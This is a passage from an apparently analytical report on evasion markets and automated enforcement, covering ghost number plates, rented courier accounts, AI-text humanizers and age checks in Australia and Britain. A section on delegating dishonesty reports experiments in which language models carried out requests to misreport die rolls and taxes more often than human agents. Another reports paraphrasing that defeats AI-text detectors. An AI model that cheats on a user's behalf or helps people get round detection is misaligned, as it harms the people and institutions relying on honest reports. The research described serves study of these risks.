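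The reoffending came after the survey, so it can't have caused the users' answers. An intention to reoffend could have, because a user who has already decided to keep posting the same insults has a reason to call the process unfair. The analysis controlled for earlier violations, but only those Twitter had caught in the previous six months. Political views could also affect both perceived fairness and reoffending. Users who valued free speech more reoffended slightly more, and those who valued feeling safe more reoffended less. The model controlled for these two values, but one question about each is unlikely to capture a user's whole political outlook.

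These last problems probably make the effect of fairness look bigger than it is, while noisy measurement makes it look smaller. A fall of two or three points is therefore a reasonable estimate of the difference in reoffending between people with different opinions of fairness, but it probably overstates how much an enforcer would reduce reoffending by improving its procedures. An experiment could narrow the range by sending every violator the same facts about the offence and the rule, and randomly varying only whether somebody reads and answers the violator's reply.

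## How evasion markets form and what limits them

People can often pay somebody to lower their chance of a penalty, which the compliance model has so far treated as something the enforcer sets. An evasion market is the trade in tools, accounts, identities or services that help people evade enforcement. Where one exists, better detection may improve compliance much less than the enforcer expects.

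### When evasion is worth paying for

In the model, a person complies when the benefit of breaking the rule is no greater than the expected fine plus *m*, the felt obligation to obey. Now suppose a seller offers a tool that lowers the chance of a penalty from *p* to *p*′. It costs *k* for one period, in which the buyer decides once whether to obey. If the fine is *F*, a violator with the tool expects to pay *k* + *p*′*F*, and a violator without it expects to pay *pF*. The tool is worth buying when:

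*k* < (*p* − *p*′)*F*

Suppose the fine is 200 and the tool costs 30. As in the earlier example, benefits are spread evenly from 0 to 200 and there are no false penalties. With weak detection, if the tool cuts the chance of a penalty from 0.05 to 0.01, it saves a violator 8 in expected fines. That is less than its price, so nobody buys it. If AI raises the chance of a penalty to 0.9 and the tool cuts that to 0.1, it saves 160. A violator then pays 50 (30 for the tool and 20 in expected fines) instead of 180.

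| Situation | Violator's expected cost | Compliance when *m* = 40 | Compliance when *m* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak detection | 10 | 25% | 5% |
| Strong detection, no tool on sale | 180 | 100% | 90% |
| Strong detection, tool costs 30 | 50 | 45% | 25% |
| Strong detection, tool is free | 20 | 30% | 10% |
| Strong detection, tool costs 30, fine doubled to 400 | 70 | 55% | 35% |

Strong detection creates the demand for evasion here. Even with the evasion tool on sale, compliance is 20 percentage points higher than under weak detection. But cheap evasion makes legitimacy matter again. If people lost their sense of duty, compliance would fall by almost half, compared with a tenth without the tool.

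If the tool always leaves a 0.1 chance of a penalty, people start buying it once *p* passes 0.25, where the expected fine equals the 50 that evasion costs. Raising *p* from there to 0.9 does not further deter anyone willing to buy. A higher fine helps only a little, because a tool user expects to pay a tenth of the increase. The enforcer would do better to make tools more expensive or less effective.

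These figures assume that everybody knows where to buy the tool and is willing to buy it. If only one person in five meets both conditions, and those people gain no more from violating the rule than anyone else, compliance is 89 per cent with the sense of duty and 77 per cent without it. Some people who would speed may be unwilling to disguise a number plate. Others may worry about a separate penalty for the tool, or about giving the seller their card details.

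### What it costs to supply evasion

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, work out what price sellers must charge when the authorities pursue them. Their main example is drugs, but the reasoning applies to any banned product. In slightly different notation, let *c* be the cost of making one unit if it were legal, *a* the extra cost of concealment, *s* the chance that the authorities seize the unit, and *G* the penalty when they do. Sellers expect to spend *c* + *a* + *sG* on each unit they make, but they get to sell only a share 1 − *s* of them. Competition therefore pushes the price to:

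price = (*c* + *a* + *sG*) / (1 − *s*)

If production costs 10, concealment costs 5, the chance of seizure is 0.1 and the penalty is 100, the price is about 28. Doubling the penalty raises it to about 39, even if sellers spend no more on concealment. Sellers as a group profit no more than before, but those who avoid capture now make 24 per unit instead of 13.

The elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1 per cent. Becker and colleagues put it at about −0.5 for illegal drugs, though estimates vary widely. At that elasticity, a 10 per cent price rise cuts purchases by about 5 per cent, so total spending rises by about 5 per cent. For small changes, the percentage change in spending is about (1 + elasticity) times the percentage change in price. Enforcement that raises prices can therefore reduce the use of a product while drawing more resources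 into supplying it.

Demand for a cheap evasion tool may be just as insensitive to price. In the strong-detection example with no sense of duty, doubling the tool's price from 30 to 60 would reduce the share of people buying it only from 75 to 60 per cent, so sellers' revenue would rise by 60 per cent. Above a price of 160, however, the tool costs more than it saves, and violators would rather risk the fine.

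Becker and colleagues also recommend concentrating punishment on marginal sellers, who can barely cover their costs and tend to be small, new and financially weak. Driving them out raises the price buyers pay, whereas pursuing the most efficient sellers mostly reduces those sellers' profits, because they would stay in business anyway.

An enforcer can also try persuasion. Becker and colleagues find that campaigns to reduce demand for illegal goods can be worthwhile, because lower demand also saves on enforcement. By the same logic, an enforcer has a financial reason to care about legitimacy, since each person who accepts the rule is one fewer customer for the evasion tool.

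### How supply recovered under Prohibition

The United States banned the sale of alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Nobody kept records of illegal sales, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated consumption from statistics on deaths, mental health and crime. Consumption fell at first to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose over the next several years to 60–70 per cent. A study of the early period alone would have found a reduction of about 70 per cent, roughly twice the later reduction of 30–40 per cent.

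One reason for the recovery may be that illegal supply takes time to organise. Becker and colleagues note that most legal brewers and distillers left the industry, and firms better at evading or bribing the police replaced them. Compliance with a new AI camera could similarly be high at first, while sellers develop an evasion tool and drivers hear about it.

Other work on Prohibition finds smaller effects. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. One explanation he offers, which has some support in the data, is that prices did not rise much because black-market suppliers could evade regulations and taxes cheaply. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, found that state-level bans had minimal effect on deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease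 that heavy drinking can cause. All these estimates rely on indirect signs of drinking, which also respond to changes in medicine, policing and alcohol quality. The estimates are therefore better evidence that supply partly recovered than of exactly how much people drank.

Prohibition may also have shifted people towards drinks that were easier to hide. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes drug prohibition, cites data in which beer prices rose by more than 700 per cent and spirits prices by 270 per cent. It argues that beer prices rose more because beer is bulky, so each drink costs more to conceal.

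### Where software differs from contraband

Sellers of evasion software pay most of their costs before the first sale, whereas a smuggler must make, hide and move every bottle. If a tool costs 100,000 to develop and 2 per customer to run, the average cost per customer is 102 with 1,000 customers but only 4 with 50,000. Such a market may not form at all while few people want to evade the rules. Once strict enforcement makes many people want to evade them, the tool can become very cheap, although rising demand for something scarce usually raises its price.

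This also changes the advice about punishing sellers. Marginal sellers affect the price of drugs because more efficient sellers can't easily supply everybody. A single software company could supply everybody, so closing its weaker competitors might barely reduce supply. A fixed penalty per seller also matters little when the seller can spread it over thousands of customers.

An enforcer that updates its detector may disable every copy of an evasion tool on the same day. The seller then has to pay part of the development cost again, and if this happens every month, a tool with few customers may never be profitable. Frequent updates only help, though, if they don't also lead to more penalties for people who followed the rules.

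Fraud also limits evasion markets. Becker and colleagues point out that courts won't enforce contracts between suppliers of illegal goods. Buyers of an illegal service are also unlikely to sue for a refund. Suppose half the tools on sale do nothing and buyers can't tell which. In the strong-detection example, a buyer's expected fine rises from 20 to 100, for a total cost of 130. That is still less than the expected fine of 180 without a tool, so violators keep buying, but compliance rises to 85 per cent with the sense of duty and 65 per cent without it. Violators would stop buying only if more than four in five tools were useless. Sellers with a good reputation can charge more, so they have a reason to offer guarantees and display reviews.

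### Number plates that cameras can't read

Drivers in Britain can buy number plates that defeat traffic cameras. "Ghost plates" look normal to a person but are hard for cameras to read, while cloned plates carry another vehicle's registration. The Chartered Trading Standards Institute's *CTSI calls for tougher penalties* (2025) reports that ghost plates cost as little as £30 online. Buying them is legal, and using one on a public road typically brings a £100 fine with no penalty points. Minor speeding brings the same fine and three points, so a driver can face a lighter punishment for hiding from the camera than for speeding.

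The best description of buyers comes from police operations. *Identifying ghost license plates* (College of Policing, 2025) reports that Greater Manchester Police first became concerned about taxi drivers who used the plates to avoid parking fees at Manchester Airport. Officers later identified 230 vehicles with ghost plates, and some of the vehicles were linked to burglaries and armed robberies. Police look hardest where they expect serious crime, so these cases probably overstate the share of buyers who are serious criminals.

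A number plate bought to evade one camera-enforced charge also works against other cameras. If a taxi driver saves £5 on each airport visit, a £30 plate pays for itself after six visits, and the driver can then evade speed cameras, tolls and clean-air charges at no extra cost. Adding one more charge to the camera network can therefore weaken enforcement of rules that drivers previously had too little reason to evade.

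#### How many drivers use them

The most widely repeated estimate for Britain is one plate in 15. The Trading Standards institute says that around one in 15 "may be illegible" to cameras, citing unspecified recent reports. A parliamentary group's December 2025 report gave the same figure and was just as vague about its source, according to Regtransfers' *UK's flawed number plates system "a threat to national security"*. News coverage by Lancefield (2025) turned this into an estimate that up to one in 15 vehicles may use plates designed to evade cameras. Dirt and damage can also make a plate illegible, so one in 15 is better treated as an upper limit on the share of plates designed for evasion.

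Regtransfers, which sells number plates, also notes that the inquiry's funders included the plate manufacturers' association. Established manufacturers could gain from the report's proposals to restrict who may sell plates. That is a reason to want better figures, though it does not make the proposals wrong.

Direct counts are more reliable but harder to interpret. Road Safety GB's *Operation Phantom exposes thousands of illegal ‘ghost plates’ in Birmingham* (2025) reports that a pilot of new cameras detected 2,961 vehicles with ghost plates in two weeks. We can't turn this into a rate without knowing how many vehicles passed the cameras. According to the parliamentary report, 10–15 per cent of traffic offences in London, around 13,000 a month, went unpunished because the registration was unreadable. That rate is a share of recorded offences, where evaders are likely to be overrepresented.

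New York has the best administrative records. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation's Speed Camera Program* (2024) found that in the first half of 2023, the camera contractor rejected 748,468 speeding events because the plate was missing or temporary. Obstructed plates brought the total to more than a million. The auditors estimated that the city would forgo $108 million in fines that year. Their estimate assumes that every driver would have paid the $50 fine, and it includes events with innocent causes, such as a legal temporary plate or another vehicle blocking the view. The Manhattan Borough President's *Ghost Car Governance* reports that cameras and toll stations in the city cannot read the plates of more than 5 per cent of passing vehicles each month.

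People who disguise their plates seem to break more rules. Streetsblog (2025) reported on a City Council survey of parked vehicles. Of the 768 with out-of-state plates, nearly a fifth had a plate that wasn't registered to that vehicle. Those with mismatched plates had 49 per cent more school-zone speeding violations. Investigators chose streets known for out-of-state plates, so the share is not typical of the city. The comparison also doesn't show whether reckless drivers buy false plates or drivers speed more because they have them.

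#### What the authorities have tried

The simplest response to ghost plates is to raise the penalty. Campaigners want a £1,000 fine and six penalty points in place of the usual £100. The deterrent effect would depend on how often police catch drivers. Road Safety GB's *Thousands of drivers using illegal ‘ghost plates’ to dodge speed cameras* reports that Warwickshire recorded 65 plate offences in a year. If the county had 300,000 vehicles and one in 15 had a ghost plate, a driver's yearly chance of getting caught would be about one in 300. A £1,000 fine would add about £3 to the expected yearly cost of using a £30 plate, although the points could worry people who drive for a living.

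Finding more ghost plates would make any fine more effective. Manchester City Council bought police 60 infrared devices for £8,100, or £135 each, to reveal the plates at the roadside. The devices don't work properly in daylight, and the College of Policing classes the practice as untested. In September 2026 the government announced funding for a national roads policing team that will test specialised goggles (Department for Transport, *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team*). New York State has seized vehicles instead. News 12's *Troopers seize more than 200 vehicles in ghost plates crackdown* (2026) describes one such operation on a major bridge. Seizure is a much larger penalty than a fine, so it can deter people even if operations are rare.

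AI can also help find disguised plates. Highways News' *NOW Wireless completes ‘ghost plate’ detection trial with Surrey Police* describes software that compares images of vehicles with official records and alerts nearby officers. A trial lasting a couple of hours led to 16 penalty notices and no known false positives. The result is promising, but the sample is small. If one alert in six were wrong, 16 alerts in a row would still be correct about one time in 20.

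Regulating sellers has had less success. The Public Accounts Committee's *Fifth Report* (2007–08) linked false and cloned plates to drivers avoiding congestion charges, and described a plan to register and regulate plate suppliers, then thought to number about 30,000. By the end of 2025, 34,455 were registered, many of them one-person businesses. A supplier who sells non-compliant plates can be removed from the register and fined up to £1,000, which is at most £1 a plate for someone who has sold a thousand. The parliamentary group proposed annual fees, regular audits and criminal record checks, which would probably drive out many small sellers. Larger sellers could easily replace them, so the price of non-compliant plates might rise only if the audits also changed what the larger sellers were willing to supply.

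Cloned plates harm other drivers most directly, because the fine goes to the owner of the vehicle whose plate was copied. *Crackdown on illegal number plates* (2026), by the vehicle rental trade body BVRLA, reports that suspected clones rose from 7,430 in 2021 to 11,395 in 2025. By Lando's reasoning about mistaken identity, these wrongful penalties won't necessarily make the victims more likely to speed, but they do give them good reason to trust the cameras less.

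### Rented delivery accounts

Delivery apps check a courier's identity, age and right to work when the courier opens an account. But British couriers are usually self-employed and have been able to appoint a substitute to make deliveries for them. Marketplace's *The loophole that allows UK minors to illicitly work for delivery apps* (2023) explains that the account holder was responsible for checking that the substitute was over 18. People who would fail the app's checks could therefore rent or buy access from someone who had passed.

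Buyers include people under 18 and migrants without permission to work. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre carries a piece by researchers who got to know seven undocumented couriers in 2021 and 2022, all of whom worked through rented accounts. The couriers typically struggled to pay debts and support their families, despite often working seven days a week. The researchers also interviewed 25 documented account holders, three of whom rented out their accounts to undocumented couriers. These samples are too small to show how common the trade is, but the interviews give a better idea of why people take part than police records could.

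Undercover reporters have found out what people pay to rent a delivery account. In July 2025, The Independent's *Channel migrants working as delivery drivers within hours of arriving* reported The Sun's finding that people were paying as little as £40 a week. AOL's *Why your takeaway delivery rider could be an illegal Channel migrant* describes a man who offered an account for £70 a week and had already lent out eight others. If they all brought in the same rent, he was making £560 a week from them. A renter who worked long hours could earn several times the rent. The mother of a boy who died while working under age told Marketplace that he had earned up to £200 a day.

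An app has limited power over renters because they can easily replace an account. If the app closes one, the renter can find another for perhaps £40 to £70 a week, plus some lost working time, so suspension is a much smaller penalty for the renter than for the real account holder. Renters worry more about arrest and removal from the country, which the app doesn't control. They can also lose money to the account holder, who receives the pay from the app and may keep some of it.

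There is no reliable estimate of the size of this market. Facebook groups for renting, buying and selling delivery profiles attracted more than 100,000 subscribers over about three years, but many subscribers may never have rented anything, and some probably joined several groups. The Caterer reports the government's view that only a "small minority" of drivers had used substitution to avoid right-to-work checks. Newspaper reporters who look for illegal accounts will find sellers even if the trade is small, so their success doesn't show that it is large.

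Fortune (2024) reported that Deliveroo, Uber Eats and Just Eat had agreed to stricter checks on substitutes under government pressure. Deliveroo was the first to make account holders register their substitutes. The checks may have reduced the trade in accounts, but accounts were still on sale more than a year later. In 2025 the companies also promised more frequent facial checks on the people using their accounts. These should make accounts harder to supply, because handing over a password is no longer enough. Each account also needs a real person's identity, so sellers can't produce unlimited copies as they could with software.

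### Services that disguise AI-written text

Many universities and some publishers use software that estimates whether AI wrote a piece of text. In response, companies offer "humanizers", which rewrite text so that a detector is less likely to flag it. Some are free, and others charge a monthly subscription. Their users include students who have broken a rule against using AI and marketing writers who want their work to seem human. Using a humanizer is often legal, and it counts as evasion only where a rule forbids the AI use that it hides.

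Rewriting AI-generated text can help it evade detectors. In 2023 Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues built a paraphrasing model and tested it on several detectors. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of human writing, DetectGPT detected 70.3 per cent of AI-written passages before paraphrasing and 4.6 per cent after. Detectors and language models have changed a great deal since, so these figures are too old to use in a current forecast. Commercial rewriting services may also do better or worse than this research model.

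The market is harder to measure than the one for number plates because it has no equivalent of a roadside check, and a successful purchase leaves a document that looks like any other. Figures for how many people use these services come largely from companies that sell detection or disguise, and both kinds of company benefit from making the market look large.

Some customers are trying to avoid a false penalty. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly classed an average of 61 per cent as AI-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to about 12 per cent. Even an honest writer facing such detectors has a reason to pay for rewriting. A student who would pay £3,000 to avoid a misconduct finding gains from a £30 tool if it lowers the risk of that finding by more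 than one percentage point.

False penalties lead people who never wanted to break the rule to buy evasion tools. This also makes later violations cheaper, because a student who bought a tool for protection can use it to hide real AI writing at no extra cost. Reducing false penalties may therefore shrink the market as well as the harm to innocent people.

Detector companies have responded by training their software to recognise rewritten text. Universities can avoid this contest by using supervised exams, asking students to discuss their work, or allowing AI use that students disclose. Becker and colleagues show that taxing a legal good can reduce consumption more than banning it, because legal sellers can undercut the black market. Similarly, students who can openly use AI for some tasks have less reason to pay to disguise it. A legal alternative would not help a courier who has no right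 to work.

### Do buyers reject the rule?

Evidence on what buyers think of the rules is scarce. Taxi drivers who dodge a parking fee save money whether or not they think the fee is fair. Couriers who rent accounts need an income and may or may not object to immigration law. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of buyers in any of these markets whether they consider the rule legitimate.

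Judging by the model, a thriving market would be weak evidence that people see the rule as illegitimate. Suppose half the population feels a duty to obey worth 40 and the other half feels none. In the strong-detection example with the tool priced at 30, 55 per cent of the first group and 75 per cent of the second buy it and break the rule. People who accept the rule would make up 42 per cent of the customers. Rejecting the rule makes buying more likely, but many people will buy because they have a lot to gain.

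An enforcer's best response depends on why most buyers want to evade the rule. If most reject the rule itself, explaining or changing it could shrink the market. If most only want the gain, making evasion more expensive or the tools less effective is likely to work better. A survey could help separate the two groups by asking people whether they would obey if evasion were free and certain to succeed.

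### Delegating dishonesty to AI

AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, may also affect how difficult evasion is. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) tested in a set of experiments whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by overreporting. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others gave instructions to a simple program.

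| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote an explicit rule for each number | 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

The first experiment gave its 597 participants no choice about delegating. In the second, with 801 participants, those who used a machine had chosen to, and the results were similar. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. In the model, delegation may reduce *m* without changing anyone's opinion of the rule. If delegation halved a duty worth 40, compliance in the example with a tool at 30 would fall from 45 to 35 per cent.

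When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a machine and a human agent, there was no clear difference in how often they asked for cheating. In a later tax experiment, people asked machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and humans to declare 85.0 per cent. The agents differed more in how often they complied. Human agents carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die-roll task.

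Added warnings could reduce this. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting the task in question, placed at the end of the user's instructions. More general reminders about honesty worked less well on most of the models. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all much older than those available in late 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to what current agents would do. The finding about people's instructions is less likely to be out of date. The experiments had very small stakes and no chance of a penalty. About three-quarters of participants in the ordinary-language experiments said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

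Capable agents could also make evasion tools cheaper. If an agent can do most of the programming, a tool that once cost 100,000 to develop might cost 10,000. With 1,000 customers and a running cost of 2 per customer, the average cost would fall from 102 to 12, so a market could form around a rule that affects few people. An agent could also repair the tool each time the enforcer changed its detector. Eventually a person might ask their own agent to build and maintain the tool, leaving no outside seller for the authorities to punish. Enforcement would then depend mainly on the company that provides the agent, which controls what the agent is allowed to do and what records are kept.

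The same abilities help enforcers recognise disguised plates, shared accounts and new evasion tools. Suppose AI lets an enforcer penalise tool users with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1. In the strong-detection example with no sense of duty, evasion then costs 110 and compliance rises from 25 to 55 per cent. If AI also cuts the tool's price from 30 to 5, compliance falls to 42.5 per cent. A forecast therefore needs separate estimates of how often the system catches ordinary violators, how often it catches people who paid to evade it, and how much they paid.

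## Age checks as a test of mass evasion

Age checks brought automated enforcement to millions of people within a few months, and many of them would rather avoid it. In Britain, 32 online services completed over 69 million checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months, according to *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the country's communications regulator. In December 2025, Australia made ten large social media platforms responsible for keeping under-16s from holding accounts. Many young people in both countries still reach the restricted services, but evasion is only one of the reasons.

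### How the checks work and where they fail

Face-based age estimation uses software trained on pictures of people whose ages are known. It can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. If its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, a service that admits everyone who seems to be 18 or over would let in about 37 per cent of 17-year-olds.

Services can reduce this error with a *challenge age*, much as shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. A higher challenge age keeps out more children but requires more adults to identify themselves. With a challenge age of 25, fewer than 1 per cent of 17-year-olds would be let in based on their face alone, but 84 per cent of 22-year-olds would fail and need a second check, often with a document.

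An age limit of 16 is harder to enforce this way, because many 16-year-olds have no driving licence and can't get a credit card. Australia's regulator also found that platforms let children repeat a check until it put them over 16 (The Express Tribune, 2026). If every attempt were independent, a child with a 37 per cent chance of passing each time would have a 75 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Repeated estimates of the same face tend to be similar, so the real increase would be smaller.

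Document checks compare a photo ID with a live image of the person holding it. They are more precise about age, but they exclude adults without a suitable document, and a weak check may accept someone else's. They can also reveal a person's name to whoever runs the check.

Some social media platforms infer age from what a user does on the site. This covers every user without interrupting anybody, but Ofcom has "serious doubts" about some of these systems and thinks they may have missed large numbers of children. Ofcom leaves the method off its list of age checks that can be highly effective. It also rejects self-declaration, where the user ticks a box or types a date of birth.

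Nobody knows how many adults these systems wrongly refuse. On average, British services judged 57.8 per cent of people who completed a check to be over 18 or over the challenge age. The rest included children and an unknown number of adults. Many services had no appeals process, and only six gave Ofcom figures on successful appeals.

### Who objects, and to what

Young people mostly object to the age limit itself. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the Australian online safety regulator's evaluation of its own rule, asked children aged 10 to 15 what the right age was to have a social media account. Their average answer was 13.6, while their parents' was about 15. Around two-thirds of the parents supported the law both before and after it took effect. eSafety did not ask the children whether they supported the law, but the best available evidence suggests that the average child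 would accept a lower limit.

Others reject the motive behind the law. Noah Jones, a Sydney teenager who was originally a plaintiff in a court challenge to it, called the law a stepping stone to censorship (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*). His mother said that social media frightened her too, but that banning young people from it would leave them ignorant of its dangers.

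Adults in Britain may legally watch pornography, but since July 2025 sites have had to check their age first. An adult can agree that children should not see it and still refuse to give the site a credit card or passport. In an Ofcom survey of people who had watched pornography online, eight in ten were uncomfortable with credit card checks. They were more comfortable with having their age estimated from their face or email address. One provider dropped digital identity services after a week because it saw users giving up partway through.

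Counts of people using evasion tools can't show how many people reject the age limit, because they combine adults and minors. An adult who hides their location to skip the check is not breaking the limit, while a 15-year-old who does the same defeats the rule's purpose.

### What changed in Australia

The Australian law fines platforms up to A$49.5 million but has no penalty for children or their parents. In the compliance model, a child's expected fine is therefore zero, and only the trouble of getting past a check and any sense of duty discourage the child from having an account. The law covers only accounts, so it does not try to stop children from watching videos without logging in.

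eSafety surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, and a parent of each, in November and December 2025, before the law took effect. In March and April 2026 it surveyed about a quarter of them again. The published results cover the 803 who were still under 16. The share with an account on at least one of the ten platforms fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, counting only platforms they had used in the past four weeks. The share who had used any of the platforms, with or without an account, fell from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent.

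Over 300 of the children were aged 10 to 12, and much of the use needed no account. For example, 73.6 per cent had used YouTube, but only 23.3 per cent had an account. The results therefore do not show that eight in ten teenagers defied the law.

After three months, about a quarter of the children who had accounts no longer had any. Roughly three-quarters of that group kept using at least one of the platforms without an account. The law worked as written for these children but changed less than its supporters probably hoped.

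Other surveys produced different figures, partly because they asked different questions. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 adolescents from before the law until three months after. Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily* gives the results of that study by age. *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 507 teenagers once, in March and April 2026. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity, polled 1,050 children, according to Newswav's *Two thirds of Australian teens still using social media*.

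| Survey | Who | What it measured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety | Ages 10–15 | Had their own account | 42.1% |
| eSafety | Ages 10–15 | Any use in the past four weeks | 81.5% |
| Barnes and colleagues | Ages 12–13 | Used their own account | 54% |
| Barnes and colleagues | Ages 14–15 | Used their own account | 68% |
| Barnes and colleagues | Under 16 | Any access | Over 86% |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | Ages 14–15 | Any use in the past week | 63.8% |
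| Molly Rose Foundation | Ages 12–15 who used social media before the law | Could still get into an account | About two-thirds |

In these surveys, most teenagers under 16 kept some access, but it is less clear how much the law reduced it. Bursztyn and colleagues found that 87.1 per cent of 16- to 18-year-olds, whom the law doesn't cover, had used the platforms in the past week, 23 percentage points more than the 14- and 15-year-olds. Some of that gap would probably exist without the law, because older teenagers use social media more. Even under the ban, use was 11 points higher at 15 than at 14.

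The study by Barnes and colleagues offers a better comparison because it followed the same people. Daily time on social media fell from about two and a half hours to two among 14- and 15-year-olds but stayed close to three among 16-year-olds. That suggests a modest effect, although the sample was small and the adolescents estimated their own time.

eSafety planned a six-month survey for June and July 2026 and a twelve-month one for November and December. In late October, EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) was still reporting the three-month figures. It is therefore too early to say whether access has fallen further or recovered.

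### Evasion or absent enforcement?

eSafety asked the children who still had accounts how they had kept them. They could choose several reasons, and different ones for different platforms.

| Reason for still having an account | Share | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The platform had not asked them to verify their age | 50.2% | Absent enforcement |
| The account listed their age as 16 or over | 37.1% | Unclear |
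| The platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% | Software error |
| They got around the check by some other method, such as a disguise or somebody else's ID | 12.0% | Evasion |
| A parent helped them get around it | 10.9% | Evasion |
| They opened a new account after the platform closed one | 8.5% | Evasion |
| They used a virtual private network (VPN), a service that hides a user's location | 7.4% | Evasion |
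| A parent reported the account but the platform left it open | 4.1% | Absent enforcement |
| They appealed and the platform restored the account | 2.5% | Contestation |

The labels in the last column are an interpretation. The children broke no law, so "evasion" here means acting to defeat the platform's check. A false age is hard to classify because some children may have entered it to get around the new rule, but others probably entered it years earlier, when most platforms had a minimum age of 13.

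These answers suggest that between 12 and about 39 per cent of children with accounts had evaded a check, or roughly 5 to 16 per cent of all the children surveyed. The lower figure is right if the same children gave all four evasion answers, and the higher if no child gave more than one. Counting every false age as evasion would raise the upper limit to 76 per cent of those with accounts, so a better survey would ask when the child entered the false age.

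The share of children who return after a platform closes their account is more useful for forecasting. About 156 children in the survey said a platform had closed one of their accounts because of the law, and about 30 said they still had an account because they had opened a new one after a closure. On these figures, roughly one in five returned that way. The two questions went to slightly different groups, and the calculation leaves out children who borrowed somebody else's account. Still, the figures suggest that far fewer children would have accounts if platforms closed all the accounts children now hold.

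The evidence from Barnes and colleagues also suggests that the checks were weak. About two-thirds of their participants had encountered an age check, but the most common kind was self-declaration, according to The Nightly's *Australia's social media ban ineffective with 85 per cent online*. A child who enters a false birthday has evaded a check, but one that relies almost entirely on users telling the truth.

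eSafety has an interest in blaming platforms, because it regulates them and the alternative is to blame the law. Children may also find it easier to say that nobody asked their age than to admit to a trick. Outside academics reviewed the evaluation, but they couldn't correct for answers like that. Even so, half the children with accounts gave absent enforcement as a reason, and it would take a great deal of dishonesty to turn this into a story mainly about resistance.

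#### Why the platforms did so little

The government's explanation is that the platforms want the law to fail. San Mateo Daily Journal's *Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube aren't fully complying with child account ban* quotes the communications minister, Anika Wells, accusing them of doing "the absolute bare minimum". Platforms also lose users when they check ages carefully, so they have a commercial reason to do little, whatever they think of the law.

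At first, the regulator could do little to change that calculation. By March 2026 it had "significant concerns" about five of the ten platforms, but eSafety said in its *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* that it has no "fine-issuing button" and must prove systemic failure in court. In July it told a Senate inquiry that such cases were unlikely to succeed because it couldn't force platforms to hand over key documents, according to Maguire (2026) in *Australian regulator says weak powers hinder social-media ban cases*. A bill before parliament would give it wider powers and double the maximum penalty. By October it was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Social media ban*.

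For most of the law's first year, then, neither the platforms nor the children had much reason to expect a penalty. High noncompliance in these conditions is weak evidence that children see the rule as illegitimate, because even children who fully accepted it might have kept their accounts if nobody asked them to leave.

#### Displacement to other apps

Some children tried services that the regulator had not listed. The share using Pinterest rose from 16.6 to 21.8 per cent, and the share using BeReal from 0.2 to 2.2 per cent. Daily use of messaging apps rose from 40.5 to 52.3 per cent. eSafety cautions that ordinary changes in children's habits could explain the shift between platforms. The first survey also overlapped with the start of the summer holidays.

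The move to the smallest alternatives seems to have been brief. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Compliance Update* (2026), a briefing for the minister, shows that downloads of several lesser-known apps jumped around 10 December and then fell. Bluesky had 1,571 downloads in the first week of December and 136 in the last two weeks. Children had little reason to move to an app without their friends while their old accounts still worked, so stricter enforcement could push more of them to other apps.

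### Britain's checks on pornography

British sites that show pornography had to introduce strong age checks by 25 July 2025. The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* reports Ofcom's finding that British visitors to Pornhub, the most popular site, fell 13 per cent, from 11.3 million to 9.8 million. This drop combines people who gave up, people who went to other sites, and people who used a VPN and so no longer appeared to be in Britain.

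#### How long the surge in VPN use lasted

About 650,000 people a day used VPN apps in Britain before the checks. The number rose to over 1.4 million soon after they began, then fell to about 900,000 in November. Two-thirds of the increase had gone within four months, but daily use was still nearly 40 per cent higher than before. Ofcom's *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act* confirms that the peak estimate is based on data from Apptopia, a company that tracks app use. Such data can't show what people used VPNs for.

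Surveys of children suggest that most who use VPNs do so for reasons other than evading age checks. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), commissioned by the British government, surveyed 2,299 people aged 11 to 17 in May 2026. About a quarter had used a VPN. The most common reason was to keep their activity private (30 per cent of users), while 22 per cent wanted to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games. A parent paid for the VPN in 43 per cent of cases. More than half of the users had started within the past year. The age checks were introduced during that year and may explain some of the new use, but the children also grew older and VPNs were often in the news.

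#### How many children get past a check

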